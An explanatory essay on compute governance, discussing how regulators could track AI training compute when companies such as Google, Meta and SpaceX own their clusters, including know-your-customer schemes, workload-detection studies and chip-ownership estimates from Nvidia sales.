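# Tracking AI training compute when companies own their own supercomputers

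## How AI computing power is tracked, and who owns it

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence through the computing power ("compute") it requires. Developers make large AI models by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Outsiders can often estimate how many chips a company has, and sometimes how many operations went into a model, without the company's help. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on those estimates, and they tend to assume that one company develops the model and another, usually a cloud provider, supplies the machines and keeps records of their use. But some of the largest developers, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, train models on chips they own.

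### Training runs, clusters and thresholds

A training run produces an AI model by repeatedly passing text, images or other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its outputs. Further rounds of training often follow. The developer then uses the model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Training and inference run on the same sorts of chips, chiefly Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, so an observer can't tell which one a data center is running just from the chips inside it.

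One chip is far too slow for a large training run, so developers link thousands of them into a cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) counts a system as an AI supercomputer if it is on a single campus and reaches at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "cluster" more loosely, for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even across several places. The looser usage may stay useful for longer, since Google DeepMind reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several supercomputers and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5.

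The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

A training run's compute, counted in operations (FLOP), is the cluster's peak speed multiplied by its utilisation and the length of the run. Peak speed is the chips' combined advertised maximum, in operations per second (FLOP/s). Utilisation is the share of that maximum the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had 200,000 chips and a combined peak of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A hypothetical 90-day run on the whole cluster would use about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, the figure Pilz and colleagues assume. It would use 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% and 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP at 50%.

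Deliveries, photographs and power supplies can reveal something about the number of chips and their peak speed, but utilisation and running time are known only if someone logged them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies renting out machines hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use them. When a developer runs its own machines, only the developer has the logs.

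Pilz and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, dividing the compute of the largest known training runs by their duration and by 40% to get the cluster speed each run needed. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest industry clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. A cluster's size therefore sets an upper limit on how much training compute its owner could have used in a given time, but the actual amount may be much lower.

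Regulators can set thresholds in total operations or in operations per second. A threshold in total operations, such as 10^26, applies to a model. Once a training run passes it, the developer has an obligation to the government, typically to file a report. A threshold in operations per second applies to a cluster, whatever the cluster is being used for. Sastry and colleagues treat the two as complementary, because a cluster's speed shows whether it can complete a training run of a given size. Colossus as it stood in March 2025 could have reached 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks at 40% utilisation. A speed threshold would have applied to it from the day it was switched on, before it had trained any models.

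Companies use several generations and makes of chip, so analysts convert whole fleets into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Users* (2026), an online dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. On this measure, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't measure how well a chip suits a given job, so the totals below may look more precise than they are.

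### Why compute attracted regulators

The technical inputs to an AI model are compute, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see, while Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to regulate. It is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips, and the data centres that house them use a great deal of electricity and can cover several football fields. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is also quantifiable, since anyone with access can count the chips and read their specifications.

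Computing power is also excludable. Unlike an algorithm, a chip cannot serve two users at full speed at once, and whoever holds it can cut others off, by unplugging it if necessary. Finally, very few firms supply the hardware. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

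The argument's proponents acknowledge most of its known weaknesses. In a summary of *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues concede that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability needs, so a fixed threshold catches less over time. Some capable models also take little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. Close monitoring can expose trade secrets and personal data, and whoever controls access to compute gains power that they may abuse. The summary also advises readers to be suspicious of the paper because several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI.

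None of those objections depends on who owns the machines, but the case for compute partly does. Compute remains fairly easy to detect and quantify when a developer buys its own chips, because the building is just as large and the chips can still be counted. Excludability is harder to preserve. Sastry and colleagues observe that anyone using chips must either possess them or rent them from someone who does, and the possessor can refuse access. When a developer possesses its own chips, no cloud company is in a position to refuse it, so the check has to come from outside, by legal order or through some control built into the hardware. Finding a data centre also does not identify the models inside it. According to the paper, that would require the owner to monitor and report how the computers are used.

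Regulators and analysts can track compute using four sources of information. Compute providers record who their customers are and how many chip-hours they bought. Chip sellers record what they shipped and to whom. Data centres have observable physical features, such as roofs, cooling equipment and power lines. Developers can report their own clusters and training runs, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

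### In-house, dedicated and rented

How much each route yields depends on the arrangement between the developer and the hardware, and three arrangements cover most of the field.

With an in-house cluster, the company that develops the model also owns and operates the machines. Google DeepMind works mainly on Google's fleet and Meta Superintelligence Labs mainly on Meta's. SpaceXAI, as xAI has been called since it became part of SpaceX, has done most of its work in the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres in Memphis.

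A dedicated cluster belongs to one company but exists to serve a single outside developer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site under construction where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch projects that the site will hold about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, roughly three times what OpenAI used across all sites at the end of 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced data centres in Texas and New York, built with the infrastructure company Fluidstack and "custom built" for Anthropic's workloads.

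Ordinary rented capacity is standard cloud computing, in which many customers share a provider's general fleet. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google this way, in addition to the large Indiana campus where Amazon houses much of Anthropic's compute. Even Meta has signed large cloud deals, with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, since late 2025.

The line between in-house and rented clusters is not firm. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The world's best-known in-house cluster thus became a machine rented by another developer, though its building and owner stayed the same. Leases can also be chained. For a planned phase of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's database of clusters recorded that Oracle was expected to lease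 the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. At least three companies could reasonably be said to "have" that cluster. The database sensibly lists owners and users in separate columns.

### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI supercomputers has shifted to companies. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the private share of AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Mixed ownership accounts for the remainder. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction is still hard to doubt, because companies publish less about their systems than public bodies do, and the true private share may well be higher. The shift happened because the performance of leading company systems grew 2.7-fold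 a year, compared with 1.9-fold for leading public ones. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments increasingly lack data on the AI infrastructure in their own countries, and suggest requiring companies to report it.

Within the private sector, a few firms hold most of the chips. According to Epoch AI, five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Another Epoch AI summary of its ownership data gives about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. A gap of about this size is expected because analysts piece the estimates together from sales and financial figures, and both versions show that these five firms own most of the compute.

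Neither statistic measures how much AI development happens on developers' own machines, which would require data on how the machines are used. "Private" in the supercomputer data means only that a company owns the cluster, so one that Microsoft owns and rents to a university counts as private. The 71% figure includes chips that Google reserves for its own researchers, chips that it rents to outside customers, and chips that run YouTube's video recommendations.

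### Who uses them

The best public figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), which estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference combined. The last column below adds who owned most of the hardware.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Main owner of the hardware |
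| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, with some cloud rental |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

The medians for the five largest developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI account for 3.2 million of that, or 52%. Roughly half of the five developers' compute was therefore in-house, though this estimate is very uncertain because the intervals are wide and Meta rented some of its share. That is well below the 80% that the ownership figures might suggest, but still far too much for an oversight system to leave out.

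Estimates of in-house compute vary in precision. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range of the five, with a top end only 1.3 times the bottom. It had most of its chips in two well-studied data centres and, in 2025, used them itself. For DeepMind and Meta, the top of the range is at least two and a half times the bottom, which Epoch AI attributes to uncertainty over how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI lab and everything else. Even an exact count of either company's chips would not show how many the lab had. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, perhaps 4 million H100-equivalents in operation. Epoch AI notes that, by Google's own account, about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. The rest goes to DeepMind and to internal systems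 such as recommendation engines. Meta's chips serve both its lab and the software that ranks posts and advertisements.

OpenAI's range is fairly narrow for a different reason. It is the only one of the five to have published its total capacity over time, measured in electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. But even a good estimate of the compute a company uses doesn't show how much goes to training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. It had earlier estimated that in 2024 most of the research compute went to experiments and a minority to final training runs. Estimating the compute for a single training run from the number of chips a company owns requires knowing several internal decisions of this kind, and when the company uses its own supercomputers, no outside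 supplier or customer has a record of them.

### Are OpenAI and Anthropic still tenants?

In the narrow legal sense, OpenAI and Anthropic still rent nearly all of their computing power. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) put OpenAI's capital spending at $46 million a quarter, too little to buy a large computing cluster. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing similarly shows that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

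Until recently, OpenAI and Anthropic depended almost entirely on the hyperscalers, but they have begun signing leases with other companies. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). That is more than five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. The same month, Hsiao's *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity* (2026) reported a six-year rental at a campus that Nscale plans in West Virginia. Dina's *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (2026) described more US sites that the investors Macquarie and GIC will own and Anthropic will rent. In September, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that Anthropic was in early talks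 to become the direct tenant of up to another gigawatt, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers.

Anthropic calls this strategy Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, explains that partners will secure the land and power and continue to manage the data centres. Anthropic will lease the compute from them, paying $125.2 billion in rent over five-year terms. The company expects Direct to take a growing share of its compute spending. As described, these are dedicated clusters with an outside owner and operator. Whether the operator will have the kind of usage records a cloud company keeps probably depends on the contract.

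The filing also gives a competitive reason for the move. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as supplying it, and the filing warns that they may "gain insight" into its business and its compute requirements. Proposals for oversight through cloud companies rely on much the same information, which a developer has commercial reasons to want to limit, whatever it thinks about regulation.

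SpaceX, by contrast, now rents computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Labels such as "cloud customer" and "in-house developer" therefore describe a company only at a given date, and sometimes only one of its buildings. Still, in much of frontier development, one company owns the chips, runs the data centre and trains the model. Which of the four routes still gives an outsider something to check in those cases?

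## Oversight through compute providers when the provider is the developer

The first approach relies on compute providers, the companies that supply computing power to AI developers. In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use these companies much as they use banks to fight money laundering. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, keep records, report suspicious transactions and sometimes freeze accounts, so the state does not have to monitor every payment itself. Compute providers also know a lot about their customers, and far fewer companies can host a large training run than can open a bank account.

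The proposal gives providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they log who used which machines and for how long. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether customers are doing what they said they would do. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. The scheme is easiest to follow when the provider and the developer are separate companies.

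### Renting a cluster under the scheme

Suppose a developer asks a cloud company for 40,000 H100s for three months. The provider first has to find out who the developer is, a duty known in banking as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what the provider might ask for: proof of incorporation, a tax number, the names of the directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would compare the answers with official registries, sanctions lists and export-control lists. It would also keep a running total of every customer's chip-hours, so it could start these checks before a customer reached the threshold.

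Compute providers already collect names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses, but customers can fake much of this. Banks investigate risky clients more closely, sometimes commissioning intelligence reports on their owners, and Heim and colleagues think compute providers could do the same. The cost would be tolerable because so few customers rent compute on a large scale.

Next, the customer declares what it wants the machines for, such as training one large model, training several small ones, or running a finished model for its users. The provider can't simply look inside to check, because cloud companies promise not to inspect their customers' code and data, and some sell "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of the hardware to make inspection technically impossible.

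The provider can still compare the declaration with outward signs, a method called workload classification. A customer who orders tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network is probably planning a large training run. Heim and colleagues expected such a run to keep the chips about equally busy throughout, produce regular patterns of traffic between machines, and exchange little data with the internet. They interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often already collect data on these signs to tune their services. If the signs are ambiguous or contradict the declaration, the provider asks the customer for an explanation.

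Compute accounting then estimates how many operations the customer has used. The simple method calculates this from the chips and hours billed and an assumed utilisation rate. The more exact method uses measurements such as counters on the chips, memory traffic and power draw. Both methods estimate the customer's total, which is an upper limit on the operations used in any single training run.

| Data | Step that uses it | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
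| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer details (name, address, payment, IP address) | Identity check | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data (type and number of chips, hours) | Classification, accounting | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster data (power, network traffic between machines) | Classification, accounting | Yes | Only by changing the workload, probably at some cost in speed |
| Machine data (how busy the chips and their memory are) | Classification, accounting | Some do | Only by changing the workload, probably at some cost in speed |
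| Code, training data and settings | Detailed checks of a model or dataset | No | The provider normally can't see it |

After that, the provider may have to report to the regulator. Heim and colleagues propose that it keep most records to itself and share information when the law requires a report or when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Finally, the provider can refuse service. Cloud companies routinely close accounts, but they can't yet block a particular model without seeing the customer's code.

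The United States began to write parts of this procedure into law. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. Early in 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report such training runs. The rule would also have let the government make providers cut off foreign customers with a record of malicious hacking. It would not have applied to an American company training a model on its own chips. The order did require American developers to report their own training runs, but it didn't provide for anyone to check those reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

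### How many chips make 10^26 operations?

The order's reporting threshold for a training run was 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues state in a footnote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s to reach it in 90 days at 34% utilisation. The arithmetic gives a lower number. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in standard 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds, so:

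operations per chip = 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.62 × 10^21

chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (2.62 × 10^21) ≈ 38,000

With 60,000 chips, the run would reach about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The footnote doesn't state a chip speed, but its figure would be right for a chip with a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or for a utilisation of about 22%. A provider that started its checks at 60,000 chips would miss the customer in the example above, who rented 40,000 and could have crossed the threshold.

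The same run appears on a bill as about 82 million chip-hours, whether the customer used 38,000 chips for 90 days or 100,000 chips for 34. But the bill doesn't show utilisation or number format. Those chip-hours come to about 7 × 10^25 operations at 25% utilisation and 1.5 × 10^26 at 50%, and an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Billing data alone therefore can't establish whether a run near the threshold crossed it. For a better estimate, the provider needs to read the counters on the chips, which only some providers do.

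A customer could also stay below the threshold by dividing a run among several cloud companies, as people do with bank deposits in what is called structuring. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be difficult with AI. If the threshold is slightly above the largest current models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. They also recommend tracking how fast a customer uses compute, since a high rate at one provider can reveal part of a larger run. The argument depends on regulators keeping the threshold close to the frontier. It also works best if providers share information, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this.

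### Can a provider recognise training?

When Heim and colleagues wrote, the evidence on workload classification was encouraging but thin. Their main example was the 2022 MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains technical data on more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Classifiers that Weiss and colleagues (2022) trained on this dataset distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues gave three reasons why this might not carry over to frontier clusters. Researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use. The tests covered few types and sizes of hardware. A 5% error rate may also be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

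Another problem was that nobody in those tests was trying to hide anything. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty monitoring and enforcement methods, noted that systematic tests against deliberate evasion were still lacking. Several such tests have appeared since.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, and their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, wrongly flagging about 3% of the other work. They then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier on them. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and could, for instance, train only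 while the copy rated the activity as probably harmless. Such tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining, it caught 43% to 87% of new disguises of this kind.

Disguised training was much easier to catch when it was spread over several chips, because the traffic between the chips revealed it. The detection rate was 99.6% or more. That is promising for large clusters, but the biggest machines tested had eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari also point to a physical reason why training is hard to hide. When a model trains on a piece of text, calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation as processing the text. A developer can spread that extra work out or mix it with other jobs, but can't skip it.

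Measurements can also be taken from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't encountered. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. Three almost completely failed to fool the classifier. The fourth mixed inference with small updates to a few added weights, and the classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%.

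A regulator probably can't put a probe on every chip, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked what a single meter on the building's power supply could detect. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), earlier research in cloud data centres found that these synchronised peaks leave only about 3% of power capacity to spare, compared with about 21% for inference.

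Kimpson and colleagues' method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step at random. In its strongest form, this hid training in most five-minute observations, but the method still flagged 87% of the runs after a full day. In small-scale tests, the disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model to the same standard. All the power data came from a simulation, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

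Together, the experiments make it plausible that a cloud company could recognise a large training run on its own machines, even if the customer tried to hide it. They don't yet show that detection would work with tens of thousands of chips.

### The same roles in an in-house cluster

When Google, Meta or SpaceXAI trains a model on its own hardware, security is the part of oversight that changes least. A company has a strong incentive to protect its own weights from theft, and the largest developers can spend as much on security as a cloud provider can. Heim and colleagues consider even good commercial security inadequate against state-backed hackers, and this applies whoever owns the data center.

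When a developer is its own compute provider, only some of the usual records exist. Ansari rates providers' billing and usage data as ready for regulators to use today, but notes that it doesn't cover machines that companies run on their own premises. Those machines still produce technical data, because nobody can operate a large cluster without monitoring power, network faults and job schedules. An in-house developer can even follow a training run across all of its sites, which separate cloud companies would struggle to do. But it has no bills from an outside provider. Billing records are the hardest data to falsify because the provider writes them and the customer complains if they are too high. An in-house lab may have an internal budget of chip-hours, but the same company keeps both sides of the account and can revise it. It may also have little reason to store the logs for long unless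 the law requires it.

This is a pity, because reliable internal accounts would show how Google divides its chips, which outsiders can only estimate.

Verification suffers most, because the company has no customer to identify and would be making its declaration to itself. Classification also becomes less reliable. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a cloud tenant, which controls only the programs it runs, and an owner of hardware, which also controls the software that reads the chips' counters. A cloud provider can read the counters independently of its tenant, but an owner can invent the numbers or replay a recording of innocent work. Their 98.2% figure therefore applies to an in-house cluster only if the chips protect their own readings from tampering, sign them cryptographically and run monitoring software that the owner can't replace.

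Gargiulo and Kulp used an outside probe for this reason, but an owner can interfere with outside measurements too. Kimpson and colleagues point out that batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the regular power swings that training causes. Data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the grid, so its presence wouldn't prove bad intent. The regulator would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

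*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an inspector first has to record the permitted work on the owner's hardware, and the owner could secretly train during the recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the detector completely missed a run that shared the chip with inference and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Testing with ordinary, undisguised training didn't expose the fault, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of it.

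The customer checks also leave a gap at inference. Egan and Heim designed them for a few large buyers running long jobs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that nobody has worked out how to apply such checks to inference, where providers handle many small, often automated requests. When a company uses its own model internally, those requests don't come from customers.

A regulator would have to order a developer that owns its compute to stop a training run, since it would be odd to rely on a company to refuse service to itself. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that US law gave the government no clear power to make even an independent provider halt a domestic customer's run, so enforcement would need new legislation whether or not the provider is also the developer.

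### Dedicated clusters

A cluster that one company owns and leases to a single developer falls in between. Someone other than the developer knows how many chips there are and when the lease began, which is enough to put a ceiling on training compute. The owner can infer little about actual use from the lease, because a tenant that reserves a whole site for years generally pays whether or not the chips are busy.

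How much more the owner knows depends largely on who runs the software. Heim and colleagues explain that when a customer has a server to itself, the provider can either keep a management layer on the machine or hand over the "bare metal" and leave all the software to the customer. With bare metal, the provider still controls the network and can presumably meter the power, but it probably loses access to the chip counters. A regulator who wanted the counter readings would have to require them in the lease.

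A cloud company that suspends one customer can often rent the chips to another. The owner of a site built for one developer can also refuse service, but may have nobody else to rent to, at least for a while. Heim and colleagues also worry about investment ties, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. SpaceX leases Colossus 1 to Anthropic and also competes with it. SpaceX would therefore have little reason to cover up a violation, but Anthropic will not want a competitor to see detailed data on its training runs.

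Chained leases, like the one planned at Abilene, make it unclear which company counts as the provider. Egan and Heim propose that providers look into sublessors where relevant. The simplest rule would probably put the duties on whoever operates the machines and require every company in the chain to tell the operator who the final user is.

### Replacing the missing second party

Egan and Heim said their scheme might be extended to in-house compute, but that this needed more research. A few months later, Heim and colleagues included it. Their definition of compute providers covers companies that supply computing power mainly to their own staff, such as Meta, and they insist that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. This would be useful because it would require in-house developers to keep logs and make falsifying them an offence. However, these companies would be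 reporting on their own activity rather than on a customer's.

They recognise that such companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both the provider and the developer profit from rapid progress, and they propose several remedies.

Outside scrutiny matters most because only it can produce independent evidence about a particular training run. It could include spot checks, investigations and direct inspections. Heim and colleagues also mention cryptographic proofs that would let a regulator confirm compute use without entering the building, though these still need research. But the regulator would have to do the work that the scheme was meant to give to providers. That seems manageable because so few companies train frontier models on their own chips. It is less clear whether inspectors could learn enough from a visit.

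A whistleblower scheme would be cheap by comparison. Many people work on a large training run, and any of them might know that a report was false. US law already rewards tips about money laundering, and Congress strengthened the rewards in 2022. But tips arrive by chance, and an employee who knows about a hidden run may not know how many operations it used. The scheme would work best alongside a duty to keep logs, so that a regulator who received a tip would know which records to demand.

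Governments could also license compute providers, or let them buy advanced chips only if they comply. Either measure would help enforce the rules, and the history of banking suggests that enforcement is needed. Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Withdrawing a licence may be too drastic to be a credible threat if the same data centres also run search, email or other companies' systems, so a regulator would also need smaller penalties. Google designs its own TPUs, so a condition on chip purchases would affect it only if the condition also covered chip manufacturers. Even with licensing, the regulator would still have to detect a violation before it could punish it.

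The most radical remedy is to separate providers from developers. Heim and colleagues want rules to keep the two independent enough, and suggest using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. For a company like Google, full separation would mean splitting off its data centres, which is a very large intervention to obtain trustworthy training records. A milder rule could require the infrastructure division itself to report to the regulator, a little like a bank's compliance department. Its staff would still work for the developer, so this would probably catch careless reporting more often than deliberate concealment.

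Even fully separating the compute provider from the developer would guarantee less oversight than it seems to, because an independent cloud company earns its money from the customers it is supposed to police and especially wants to keep one that rents 40,000 chips. But it does have records that the developer can't alter. When a developer owns its cluster, the companies most likely to have such records are those that made and sold the chips.

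## Counting the chips a company holds

Nvidia books the same revenue whether a customer rents its chips out or keeps them for its own researchers. An analyst can therefore use Nvidia's accounts to estimate roughly how many chips a large buyer owns, without seeing any cloud company's records. The most thorough public attempt is probably the dataset of chip owners that Epoch AI launched in April 2026. Epoch estimates how many chips the manufacturers sold, divides them among the main buyers and converts the result into H100-equivalents.

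### From Nvidia's revenue to one company's chips

Dividing a chip company's revenue by its average price per chip gives an estimate of how many chips it sold. In 2025, for example, AMD disclosed $390 million in sales of the MI308X, a chip made for the Chinese market. Epoch AI uses an average price of $12,000, which gives 32,500 chips. Nvidia's sales are harder to estimate because it sells several generations of chip at once, and Epoch has to take average prices from analysts and press reports. If the true average price is 10% lower than the assumed one, the company sold 11% more chips than estimated.

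Chips are also sold before they are used. Chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is often a firm that assembles servers. The finished servers then have to reach the data centre, and installing them can take weeks or months more, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that Google owned 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while about 4 million were in operation. This lag probably explains much of the difference. The count leaves out stock that the chip companies haven't yet sold. Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 was worth $21 billion, about 30% of a quarter's sales.

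The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia doesn't break down its sales by company, but it often tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. That share has stayed around 50%, though the group has changed. For most of 2025, Nvidia gave a figure for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it gave a figure for "hyperscalers", which also includes Meta.

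To divide that half among the companies, Epoch uses estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. Most of the estimates date from 2024, and Epoch adjusts them for 2025.

| Buyer | Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 (Epoch AI) | Share in 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 11% | about 13% |
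| Amazon | 196,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch estimated the 2025 shares partly by judgement. The analysts' figures put the combined share of Microsoft, Amazon and Google at 37%. Oracle presumably had less than 8%, so the four had less than 45% in total, while Nvidia was reporting about 50% for the same group. Epoch raised the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle to narrow the gap, but Nvidia's figure doesn't show which companies' shares had grown.

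Even a company's own statements don't always show how many chips it has. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) that year. That is about 50% more than Omdia estimates it bought, and Meta never confirmed whether it had met the goal.

Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the revenue. If buyers with a share *h* of the market get a discount *d*, the correction is:

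chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

The industry research firm SemiAnalysis puts the discount at 5–10%. With *h* at about 50%, the hyperscalers get 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average price implies. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares.

Epoch then compares the result with each buyer's capital spending. This works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, despite the AI building boom. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%. However, when it estimated how much of each company's capital spending could have gone to Nvidia, the result was about 11% of Nvidia's sales for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Epoch considers these results consistent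 with the analysts' estimates. They may be, but the difference between 11% and 13% is about 15% of Meta's Nvidia purchases for the year. The check is even weaker for Amazon, whose capital spending includes warehouses, and for Google, which spends heavily on data centres for its own chips.

The last step converts the chip counts into H100-equivalents, using 16-bit speed for chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI says the conversion is most accurate for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic speed than on how fast the chip can read its memory.

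To show the uncertainty, Epoch runs its model many times with different plausible inputs and publishes the median and a 90% interval. Two companies' intervals may overlap even when their ranking is fairly certain, because some errors shift both estimates in the same direction. For instance, if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch thinks, Microsoft and Meta probably both own more too.

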